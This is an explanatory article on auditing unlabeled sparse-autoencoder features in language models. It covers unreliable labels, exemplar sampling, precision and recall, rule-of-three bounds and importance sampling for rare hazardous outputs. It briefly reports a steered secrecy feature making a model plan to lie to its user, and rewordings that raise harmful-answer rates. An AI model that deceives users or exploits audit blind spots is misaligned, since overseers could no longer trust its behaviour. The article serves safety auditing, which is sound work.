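# Certifying unlabeled neural network features as benign in a safety audit

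## What is an unlabeled feature, and what could "benign" mean?

An unlabeled feature is a recurring pattern in a neural network's internal activity that researchers have isolated but cannot adequately describe in words. Features come from interpretability research, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, and researchers have split a single layer of one language model into tens of millions of them. A safety auditor who finds a feature for biological weapons at least knows what to test, but there is no obvious test for a feature that activates on fragments of timetables and source code with no apparent connection. Calling such a feature "benign" could also mean several different things.

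### From activations to features

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the model computes a list of numbers, called the activation, that later layers build on. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron, the network's basic unit. Reading an activation neuron by neuron rarely works, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

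The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons. If each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and so to a combination of neurons, then a layer with 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for far more at nearly right angles. Nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other slightly, but this does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once, and most concepts are absent from most text.

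Giving one neuron several meanings can lower the training penalty even when space is not the problem. Bricken and colleagues give the case of a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average penalty of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the penalty falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favors the neuron with two meanings. After several attempts to train networks with cleaner neurons, the team switched to taking activations apart after training.

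The tool for this is a dictionary, or sparse autoencoder: a second, smaller model that rewrites each activation x as

x = b + Σ f_j d_j + error

Here d_j is the direction of feature j, f_j is how strongly the feature fires on this token, and b is a constant offset. The dictionary computes f_j by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in x and replacing any negative result with zero. Training penalizes both the size of the error and the sum of the strengths, so that only a few features fire on any one token.

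*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, with dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features fired on an average token. The strongest features on the last word of "The Golden Gate Bridge" included one for that bridge, one for the word "bridge" in several languages and one for famous landmarks. The model's activation on a token is approximately the sum of the contributions from the features that fire.

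A dictionary's features only approximately sum to the activation. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries captured at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35 percent in an error term that inspecting individual features cannot cover. A higher percentage can also be misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on Qwen-2.5-7B that captured 99.96 percent of the variance. In that model, a few outlier values are so large that a single direction carries nearly all the variance, so any dictionary that reproduces this direction scores almost perfectly. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries missed 33 percent of the variance outside that direction.

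### How a feature gets a label

A dictionary yields numbered directions without labels. To label one, researchers collect passages on which the feature fires, called exemplars, and ask a language model what they have in common. They then score the proposed label by having a model use it alone to tell passages that trigger the feature from random ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Plausible labels often fail this kind of test. *SAEExplainer* (2026), a paper about training a better label-writer, describes a feature labeled "third-person singular verbs" that did not activate on sentences written to fit the label. It activated on the word "Hates" in film titles. Such a feature is in practice unlabeled, and it is more misleading than one with no label because a reader of the catalogue would see no gap.

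Templeton and colleagues set a stricter standard for labeling features in Claude 3 Sonnet. The concept had to be present when the feature fired, and changing the feature's activation had to change the output to match. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Few features are studied this closely, because a dictionary contains too many to inspect by hand.

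In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three interpretability researchers sorted the 16,384 features of one dictionary for Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model. Each researcher judged about a hundred features by hand, and a classifier extended those judgments to the rest. They found that 45 to 51 percent of the features had a faithful label, and 43 to 46 percent fired on passages with no coherent pattern. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because the extended judgments agreed poorly with a more careful reference set. But all three researchers found that the most common failure was the lack of a coherent pattern. Automatic scores alone would have hidden much of this failure, since simple score cutoffs classified 58 percent of the patternless features in the reference set as "well explained".

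### Why some features have none

One reason is rarity, because a rare concept may get no feature of its own. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them in their largest dictionary. They estimate that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working features to get its own feature. In a smaller dictionary, the model's information about the concept is spread across combinations of other features or left in the dictionary's reconstruction error. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested the same effect on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, three of four dictionary designs recovered 7 to 9 percent of the 3,200 and the best recovered 43 percent, nearly all from the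 most frequent.

Rarity also leaves few examples from which to write a label. In the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, 65 percent of the features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, and the team classed them as "dead". A feature that fires once in 100 million tokens would usually be classed as dead too, leaving no examples to label it from.

Other features fire often enough, but on a mixture of inputs, and sometimes the boundary of that mixture is arbitrary. In Kim and colleagues' study, one researcher found a feature that fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", except for "state", which had its own feature. Each feature looked sensible alone, and the arbitrary boundary showed only when the two were compared. Kim and colleagues also concede that some of their patternless features may deserve their own category, because these features share an effect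 on the output rather than a trigger. This is a concern for a safety audit, because a feature with incoherent exemplars may still do something quite specific.

People have no word for some patterns. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point to a small network that learned modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) using a Fourier transform, which is not how people normally add and which researchers understood only in retrospect. They also cite image models that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people will need new words for machine concepts, and *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) tries this by adding invented words to a frozen model and training only those words to stand for a concept.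 Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position*, see the lack of words as a reason to use dictionaries, which they consider better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones.

Finally, the pattern may come from the dictionary more than from the network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same model and data from different random starting points, and in one case only 30 percent of the features matched. Good label scores do not show that a feature reflects something the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that in many settings networks with random weights produced scores similar to those from trained networks. Korznikov and colleagues found that dictionaries with parts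 fixed at or near random values scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

The irreproducible features can't be dismissed as noise, because together they reflect a real region of activation space that each dictionary divides differently. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2, a small older language model. The features that almost never reappeared were rarer than the stable ones, responded mostly to surface patterns such as word fragments, and had little effect on predictions when the team removed them. Together, though, they spanned much the same region in every run.

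Irreproducible features are not always weak, however. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage did not recur in a second run. These features jointly rebuild the one dominant direction and their side effects cancel out, so removing any one of them leaves some side effects uncancelled. This is compatible with the earlier result because the pattern reverses only at the very top of the ranking, and most of the reversal disappears when the dictionary no longer has to reproduce the dominant direction. Researchers had also long wondered whether features that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens were by-products of training, but *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that they reflect real computation, such as tracking position in the text.

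### Three claims behind one word

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a leading AI company as a rigorous check of the developer's safety and security claims by an outside party with access to non-public information. It proposes that the full report go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while outsiders receive a summary or a redacted version. Based on what they read, an executive may release a model, an insurer may price a policy, and a customer may connect the model to a payment system. Most of these people will never look at a feature and will act on a word such as "benign", so it matters which of three claims the auditor means by it.

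Calling a feature benign could be a claim about its content, that it represents nothing hazardous. It could be a claim about its effect, that its activity does not cause hazardous outputs, meaning outputs or actions that the audit defined in advance as harmful. Or it could be a claim about the search, that the auditor found no hazard within a stated set of inputs and tests. An auditor can make only the search claim simply by reporting the work, because the other two are claims about the model itself.

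An invented example shows how much these can differ. Feature 8141 belongs to a dictionary of 65,536 features for a middle layer of a language model that a company sells as a coding assistant. The audit's one declared hazardous output is a program that accepts commands over a network without checking who sent them. The auditor knows the following.

- The feature fires on about one token in 100,000. In the audit's sample of 10 million tokens it fired 100 times, which gives 100 exemplars.
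- The exemplars come from train timetables, seed catalogues, parish registers and sports results. The best automatic label, "entries in tables", scores 0.55.
- On 1,000 test prompts the auditor set the feature to zero (ablation) and then pushed it to five times its highest observed strength (steering). Neither produced the hazardous output, though steering made the model write more dates and lists.
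- The feature's direction has a cosine similarity below 0.1 with each of 40 directions that earlier research had linked to dangerous concepts or behavior. On this scale 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

Because the feature is invented, the reader can also know what the auditor does not. It fires on any entry dated earlier than the one above it. This is harmless in a parish register. But when the model writes a deployment script (a program that installs software on a server) from a change log with entries out of order, the feature leads it to treat the check on who is sending commands as already in place and leave it out. In real use, about one firing in 2,000 happens in this situation. The audit's text and prompts included no change log of this kind.

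The content claim is true of feature 8141, since dates in the wrong order are not dangerous. The effect claim is false. The search claim is true for those 10 million tokens and 1,000 prompts, but adding a few dozen deployment tasks with disordered logs would have made it false without any change to the model. The harm also depends on the feature's surroundings, because the feature must fire during a deployment task. Brundage and colleagues warn against this sort of mistake, judging a whole system from a component examined in isolation. They also want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse when those no longer hold. The search claim can be written that way, but it is then much narrower than "benign" suggests.

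### A hazardous topic is not a hazard

A feature can also have alarming content and no harmful effect. Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet for deception, power-seeking, treacherous turns and making biological weapons, but cautioned readers not to infer much from their existence. They distinguish between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying". We should expect a model trained on many stories of betrayal to have a feature for betrayal, which it needs to summarize a spy novel. They also suggest that the model may use a feature for harmful AI when it explains that it was trained to be harmless.

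Their steering experiments need the same care. When they forced a secrecy feature to five times its maximum observed activation, the model planned to lie to the user. This shows that the feature can push the model toward a lie at that strength, but not that it does so in ordinary use. They make the same point about hate speech features. They next wanted to know when such features fire.

One of their examples shows that a feature for harmful topics can contribute to a refusal. When they asked Claude 3 Sonnet how to synthesize methamphetamine, it began to refuse, and the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" was one that fires on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, violence and abuse. An auditor who cleared features by topic would have flagged this one, and deleting it might have weakened the refusal.

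## What do examples of a feature firing establish?

An auditor's first evidence about an unlabeled feature is usually a set of exemplars, such as the 100 table entries on which feature 8141 fired. Exemplars show that those inputs trigger the feature. Any further conclusion, such as that the feature responds only to tables, is a generalization to text the auditor has not seen. Its strength depends on how the auditor collected the exemplars and whether it holds for new text.

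### From a corpus to a set of exemplars

To collect examples of a feature firing, researchers run a corpus (a large body of text) through the network and its dictionary and record every token on which the feature's strength is above zero. They then save a short passage around each token they choose. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) ran 2 million tokens and kept ten tokens on each side of a firing.

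Shortening a passage can remove the text that made the feature fire. Many features in that study did not fire on their own shortened passages, which suggests that they depended on text that had been cut. Feature 8141 could have this problem because it responds to the order of two dates. If the entry above is cut, the exemplar shows one ordinary line from a table.

Most features fire too often for anyone to read every case, so researchers often read the strongest firings. These tend to share an obvious theme, but weaker firings can be different. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature whose strongest firings concerned nuclear weapons and whose weaker firings concerned international conflict more broadly, such as sending troops to Afghanistan and Iraq. An auditor who read only the strongest firings would describe this feature too narrowly.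 With another feature, the same auditor could see a harmless theme and miss a dangerous use that appears at moderate strength.

Sampling across the range of strengths includes weaker firings, but the result depends on how researchers divide the range. If they space their samples evenly between the weakest and the strongest firing, the few strong firings make up much of the set, and the auditor can't tell how common weak and strong firings are. If they divide the range into bands that each contain the same number of firings, most of the samples are weak, because most firings are weak. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) compared the two approaches on an image network and found evenly spaced samples more informative, since the others crowded near zero. Delisle and Tan combine up to ten of the strongest firings with five from each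 quarter of the firings ranked by strength.

Random sampling gives every firing the same chance of being selected, so it is the simplest way to support a claim about proportions, such as that nine in ten firings occur in tables. It tends to miss rare firings, including the very strongest. It would probably also miss the harmful firings of feature 8141, which make up about one in 2,000 of its firings, unless the sample were very large. Sampling by strength would do no better unless the harmful firings were unusually strong or weak.

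Chance also has a large effect on how features score in small samples. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features in each of two language models, then drew new examples from the same corpus and scored the features again. One of their scores, purity, measures whether a feature fires strongly only on the concept its label names. The random draw accounted for 67 percent of the variation in purity in one model and 62 percent in the other. The ten features with the best scores on one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best on another. A feature may therefore look coherent in one small sample partly by chance.

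### From the BERT illusion to the coffee feature

The choice of corpus can mislead even more than the choice of firings. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, which studied single neurons in the final layer of BERT, an early Google language model, before dictionaries became a common tool. The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs when they were drawn from Quora questions, began with dates when they were drawn from Wikipedia, and described characters taking something out of a pocket or bag when they were drawn from a collection of novels. Any one of these sets alone would have supported a confident label.

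The team then measured how often this happens. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly, the sentences that scored highest along a random direction in activation space, or sentences picked at random. Both annotators found a shared pattern for 20 of 25 neurons and 27 of 33 random directions, but for only 4 of 29 random sets of sentences. Across the four corpora, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average. The sample is small, but random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences was no evidence that the neuron had a meaning of its own.

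Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to the geometry of the activations. Each corpus occupies its own region of the space, distinct enough that a simple classifier could usually tell which corpus a sentence came from. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to resemble one another. In a different corpus, a different group of similar sentences lies furthest along the same direction. The researchers advise testing every interpretation on several datasets.

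Dictionary features have similar problems. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined features of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. One was automatically labeled "references to coffee" but also fired on "coffin", and its real trigger seems to be the word fragment "coff". When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model finished a sentence about a funeral with words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labeled for Morocco fired on "morsel" and "morals". Another, labeled for drinks such as wine and coffee, fired on "cup of poison" but not on the word "coffee" by itself.

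Ronge and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such errors are, but they do show another way to make the same mistake. BERT's neurons looked different in each corpus, whereas the coffee feature could look the same in most of them, because "coffee" and "coff" both correctly describe a passage about coffee. More exemplars of the same kind would not separate the two. An auditor needs text for which the two descriptions lead to different predictions, such as a passage about a funeral that mentions a coffin. Delisle and Tan include something similar in their tests: passages on which a feature with a similar direction fires but the feature under test does not.

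The other two lessons from BERT have also held up. van der Ben and colleagues found that switching between two general collections of web text changed how features ranked by score, and on one measure the two sets of top ten features overlapped less than expected by chance. Korznikov and colleagues got high scores from partly random dictionaries, much as patterns had appeared along random directions in BERT.

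### Testing exemplars without a name

An auditor can test whether a set of exemplars shares a pattern without putting that pattern into words. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell its firings from other text, whether or not a short phrase describes it. In each trial, they showed a person five passages, and the feature fired on all but one. People found the odd one out 65 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing, and 78 percent of the time when the firings were among the strongest. If people either saw the pattern or guessed, the 65 percent figure means they saw it in about 56 percent of trials. The test covered only 56 features of a very small model, and the researchers served as the test subjects.

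A variant of the test shows that a feature's meaning can change with how strongly it fires. Paulo and Belrose gave a language model five passages on which the same feature fired, one of them from a different band of strength. When four came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, the model picked out the odd one 51 percent of the time. If strong and weak firings meant the same thing, it should have done no better than the 20 percent expected from guessing.

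A classifier can do the same job on far more text. The auditor collects passages on which the feature fires and passages on which it does not, trains a classifier on them, and has it predict where the feature will fire in text it has not seen. Two numbers then describe how good an account of the feature the exemplars provide:

precision = correctly predicted firings ÷ all predicted firings

recall = correctly predicted firings ÷ all actual firings

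Precision and recall are each misleading without the other. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires only on pictures of pets. The explanation "dog" has perfect precision, because the neuron fires on every dog, but leaves out the cats. The explanation "animal" has perfect recall, but half of the animals in the example are not pets, so its precision is 50 percent.

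Suppose the auditor of feature 8141 trains a classifier on the 100 exemplars and tests it on 200 million tokens from the coding assistant's real use. The feature fires on one token in 100,000, or 2,000 times in all.

| | Feature fires | Feature is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier predicts a firing | 800 | 40 |
| Classifier predicts silence | 1,200 | 199,997,960 |

Precision is 800 out of 840, or about 95 percent, and recall is 800 out of 2,000, or 40 percent. The classifier is right about more than 99.999 percent of tokens, but this means little because the feature is almost always inactive.

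On average, one of the 2,000 firings will be the harmful kind, in a deployment script written from a disordered change log. A classifier trained on timetables and parish registers is unlikely to predict it, so it is probably among the 1,200 firings that the classifier missed. An auditor who reported only precision would not notice, because precision leaves out the firings that the classifier failed to predict. Nearly all of the 1,200 are harmless, but the auditor should read them next. The auditor could raise recall to 100 percent by predicting a firing on every entry in every list or table, but that would be like answering "animal" in the pet example, and precision would fall sharply.

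Precision also depends on the ratio of firing to silent passages in the test. Evaluations often use equal numbers, as Delisle and Tan do with up to 50 of each. Suppose a second classifier has the same recall but wrongly predicts a firing on 0.1 percent of silent tokens. In a test on 2,000 firings and 2,000 silent tokens, it would raise two false alarms and have a precision of 99.8 percent. On the full 200 million tokens, it would raise about 200,000 false alarms, and its precision would be 0.4 percent.

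A classifier can also score well by detecting how researchers prepared the passages. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied stored tests for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionary features. In these tests, a language model reads a label and a passage with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. Neuronpedia's software had centered 91.3 percent of the firing passages exactly on the strongest token. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the center token is marked. The rule scored 0.979, while the language models scored 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code, and under a less favorable assumption the rule scored 0.880.

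This does not show that the language models cheated, and in the few cases where the cue pointed to the wrong answer, they rarely followed it. But a classifier trained on the passages is more likely to rely on the cue. When Chen trained a small scorer on the stored passages, its score fell 63 percent on natural text cut at random points. An auditor should therefore cut test passages at random and report the classifier's score beside that of the best rule that ignores the content.

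### When similar text leaves the feature silent

A feature can also fail to fire on text that closely resembles its exemplars. Tian and colleagues call the rate at which it does fire on such text "feature sensitivity". To measure it, they gave a language model 15 exemplars of each feature and no label, had it write ten new passages with the same properties, and counted how many made the feature fire. Feature sensitivity differs from an audit's sensitivity, which is the share of real hazards the audit detects.

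In dictionaries of about 65,000 features for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the average was between 0.92 and 0.94. In dictionaries of about a million features, it was between 0.85 and 0.87. Among 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth. The writing model probably did not cause the failures. Human raters who did not know where each passage came from judged 79 percent of the failed passages indistinguishable from the exemplars, compared with 83 percent of real exemplars.

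These averages probably make the dictionaries look better than they are. Tian and colleagues left out features that fired fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens and features that did not fire on their own shortened passages. In the million-feature dictionaries, this removed 79 percent of the features, including the rare ones that most worry an auditor.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested the sensitivity of less common features by paraphrasing texts and checking whether the same features still fired. They used dictionaries that allow only a fixed number of features, k, to fire at once. As they enlarged a GPT-2 dictionary from 3,072 to 12,288 features and raised k from 32 to 128, the sensitivity of the less common features fell from 0.650 to 0.585, while that of the most common features stayed above 0.95. On a larger set of texts not used to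 design the study, the sensitivity of the less common features in the larger dictionary was only 0.467. Even these features fired on between 0.5 and 5 percent of activations, far more often than feature 8141.

This happens because a feature that only just makes the top k can lose its place when a paraphrase slightly changes the scores. In one case, a feature ranked last in the top 128 dropped to 155th after a rewording that kept the meaning, and stopped firing. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent for those furthest from it. A change to the training method raised the figure from 0.467 to 0.555 in GPT-2 but did not help in Gemma-2-9B. Huang and colleagues also caution that some features respond to wording, and those should stop firing when the wording changes.

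The two studies disagree about which dictionary settings make exemplars less reliable. Huang and colleagues varied the number of active features and the dictionary size separately, and found that more active features made results worse while dictionary size hardly mattered. Tian and colleagues found that larger dictionaries were less sensitive and that more active features went with slightly higher sensitivity. The studies used different tests and different groups of features, so each may be right about what it tested, but an auditor can't yet predict from a dictionary's design how far to trust its exemplars.

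Combining topics can also stop features from firing. In *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), an experiment on artificial data, inputs that combined two concepts rarely activated unexpected features, but some features that fired on one concept alone did not fire on the pair. If real models behave the same way, examples from single-topic text may be a poor guide to how a feature behaves in a long prompt that mixes several topics.

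High feature sensitivity is weaker evidence than it seems that a feature is benign. Tian and colleagues measure how often the feature fires on text that resembles the exemplars, which is close to measuring the precision of the exemplars as an account of the feature. Their test does not measure recall, the share of all the feature's firings that resemble the exemplars. A feature could score a perfect 1.0 on their test even if 1,200 of its 2,000 firings were on text unlike any of the exemplars.

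### What a clean set supports

The auditor of feature 8141 read all 100 firings in the sample, so no selection rule could have hidden a hazardous one. The auditor can report that the feature fired on entries in tables and lists in this corpus, and that nothing in those passages was hazardous. To extend the claim to the product, the auditor would need text from the product's real use, a random sample of firings as well as the strongest ones, and a measurement of the classifier's recall, with someone reading the firings it missed.

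Even then, the exemplars would not show the feature's effect, because an exemplar records only the text that made the feature fire. If the reader found the one harmful firing among the 1,200, they would see only a change log with a date out of order, not the harmful script that the model writes next.

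## How many samples would rule out a rare, dangerous activation?

Suppose the auditor of feature 8141 reads exemplars and also lets the model finish its answer for each firing, checks the answer for the hazardous output, and classifies the firing as harmless or hazardous. If all the firings are harmless, basic probability gives an upper limit on how common hazardous firings can be. The limit falls slowly as the sample grows, and it holds only if the auditor sampled the firings in the right way.

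### The rule of three

Let p be the share of the feature's firings that are hazardous, and suppose the auditor draws n firings independently and at random. Each one is harmless with probability 1 − p, so all n are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, the auditor rules out any value of p that would produce a clean sample less than 5 percent of the time. The boundary lies where

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

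Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If none of n randomly sampled firings is hazardous, then with 95 percent confidence the hazardous fraction p of all firings is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean firings, up to 0.3 percent of firings could still be hazardous. If the feature fires 10 million times in deployment, that is up to 30,000 hazardous firings. The 95 percent confidence means that if p were higher than 3/n, a clean sample of this size would turn up less than one time in 20. It does not mean that p has a 95 percent chance of lying below 3/n.

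In the product's real use, about one in 2,000 firings of feature 8141 is hazardous. The table compares the bound from a clean sample with the chance that a random sample of this feature's firings would be clean anyway.

| Clean firings | Upper bound on hazardous share | Hazardous firings allowed in 10 million | Chance of a clean sample for feature 8141 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 | 95% |
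| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 | 61% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5,000 | 5% |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 | practically 0 |

The auditor's 100 firings therefore gave very little evidence about a hazard this rare. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one hazardous firing, the auditor would need about 6,000 firings, which means running the model on 600 million tokens of real use.

Suppose a feature fires 100 times in 10 million tokens, with no hazardous case. Reporting no hazardous case in 10 million tokens sounds stronger than reporting none in 100 firings, but both give the same bound. Applied to tokens, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three hazardous cases in 10 million, or 300 in a billion. Applied to firings, it gives an upper bound of 3 percent, which is also 300 of the 10,000 firings expected in a billion tokens.

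To lower the bound to one hazardous firing over a whole deployment, as in the last row of the table, the auditor needs about three times as many clean firings as the deployment will contain. If the deployment will contain 10 million firings of a feature as rare as 8141, the auditor needs about 30 million clean firings, which means 3 trillion tokens of text. A person who spent ten seconds on each firing would need about 40 years of full-time work to review them.

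A language model could do the reading, but it would miss some hazards. If it recognizes a share s of them, the bound becomes 3/(s × n), so a model that catches half of them doubles the bound. A clean sample puts no limit on the rate of any kind of hazard that the model never recognizes.

### When the rule does not apply

The rule assumes that every firing had the same chance of entering the sample. Auditors often read the strongest firings first, which breaks this assumption. If a feature fires 10 million times and the auditor reads the 1,000 strongest, the other 9,999,000 have no chance of being selected. Millions of moderately strong firings could be hazardous and the sample would still be clean. Reading the strongest firings is a reasonable way to look for a hazard, but a clean result puts no bound on how often the rest are hazardous.

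The firings must also be independent, and firings from the same document usually are not. Suppose 1,000 firings come from 20 long timetables, 50 from each. If the danger depends on the kind of document, the 50 firings in one timetable count as one observation, so n is 20 and the bound is about 14 percent instead of 0.3 percent. Intermediate cases are more common. Survey statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With 50 firings per document and a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,000 firings are equivalent to about 170 independent ones, and the bound rises to 1.8 percent. The auditor can avoid this by sampling one random firing from each document, although long documents then count for less than they should.

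A language model's answers also vary from one run to the next, so one harmless answer does not show that the passage behind it is safe. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests, but when the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. An auditor should therefore generate answers with the same randomness as the product. The rule of three then bounds the average risk per answer, but not the risk from a particular input that users send thousands of times.

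The bound applies only to the kind of input the auditor sampled. If every kind of input is at most r times as common in deployment as in the sample, the hazardous share can be at most r times as high, and the bound becomes 3r/n. Suppose that deployment scripts written from disordered change logs accounted for one in 100,000 firings on web text and one in 2,000 in the coding assistant's use. Then r is at least 50, and 1,000 clean firings from web text would give a bound no lower than 15 percent. In the audit of feature 8141, the sample contained no such change logs, so there is no finite r, and a larger sample of the same text would not help.

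Small changes to a request can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer about once in 8 million tries. For the worst of the 25 rewordings, the estimate was 28 percent. This example is extreme, but shifts of several orders of magnitude were common in their results.

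### Making rare cases common

Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed by drawing inputs or answers on which the hazard is more common, then correcting for the change. If P(x) is the ordinary probability of a case x and Q(x) is its probability under the new sampling, each hazardous case counts as P(x)/Q(x) of a case. Suppose a hazard occurs once in a million cases and the new sampling makes every hazardous case 1,000 times as likely. In 10,000 draws the auditor might find 12 hazardous cases. Each counts as a thousandth of a case, so the estimate is 0.012/10,000, or 1.2 in a million. Ordinary sampling with 10,000 draws would almost certainly have found none.

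*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares estimation methods on three small language models with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated how often a model would choose a particular token next when given random text of a certain type. The true probabilities, measured with about 4 billion samples, lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually have returned zero. Importance sampling gave the best estimates. One version separately raised the probability of each input token that made the target output more likely, and it did better on the smaller models. Another changed the text one token at a time, which let it find tokens that work in combination, and it did better on the larger models.

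Importance sampling still has to find the hazardous cases, and it returns an estimate of zero when it finds none. Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that this often happens with the rarest tokens. This is a serious error for an auditor because a safe model would also produce an estimate of zero.

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to a model's answers instead of its inputs. They made an unsafe version of each model by steering it with a direction associated with harmful answers, sampled answers from the unsafe version, and weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

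The check on these estimates used 10,000 ordinary answers per request. By the rule of three, that many clean answers rule out only rates above 3 in 10,000, so the check could not confirm much smaller estimates such as one in 8 million. The high estimates have better support, because the rewordings with the highest estimated risk produced harmful answers after only a few ordinary samples.

An auditor could use this method without a label for the feature, since the audit has already specified which output is hazardous. But the method estimates the risk only for inputs the auditor already has. It would show that the coding assistant sometimes omits the security check when given a disordered change log, but only if the auditor had included one.

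### Extrapolating from what the sample shows

Other methods estimate the probability of a hazard without finding an example of it. Wu and Hilton call one family of these methods activation extrapolation. Their main version splits each sampled activation into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This creates about 4 billion artificial activations from 65,536 real ones, and the estimate is the share of the artificial activations that would produce the target token. This method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling.

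The method's weak point is its assumption that the two parts are independent, because uncorrelated quantities can still tend to take extreme values together, or never do so. Parulekar and Liu found that in practice the method mostly overestimates the probability of rare events. They also object that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using tokens whose true probabilities were known. A real audit would not have such tokens.

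Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of one in a billion can be split into nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, the method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target token, copies them, and moves the copies slightly while keeping them similar to the model's usual activations. It then multiplies the steps' probabilities to get the estimate. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, it beat Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more, Wu and Hilton's method could do better because it tends to overestimate, so an auditor who must not miss a hazard might reasonably prefer it despite its lower accuracy.

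These experiments concerned single output tokens in very small models. Similar methods might estimate how often a dictionary feature would reach a strength that nobody has observed. Such an estimate would not show whether the feature does any harm at that strength.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behavior, even if it almost never does. The highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries, and extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that its logarithm should follow a power law. They fit this law to the ten riskiest queries and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

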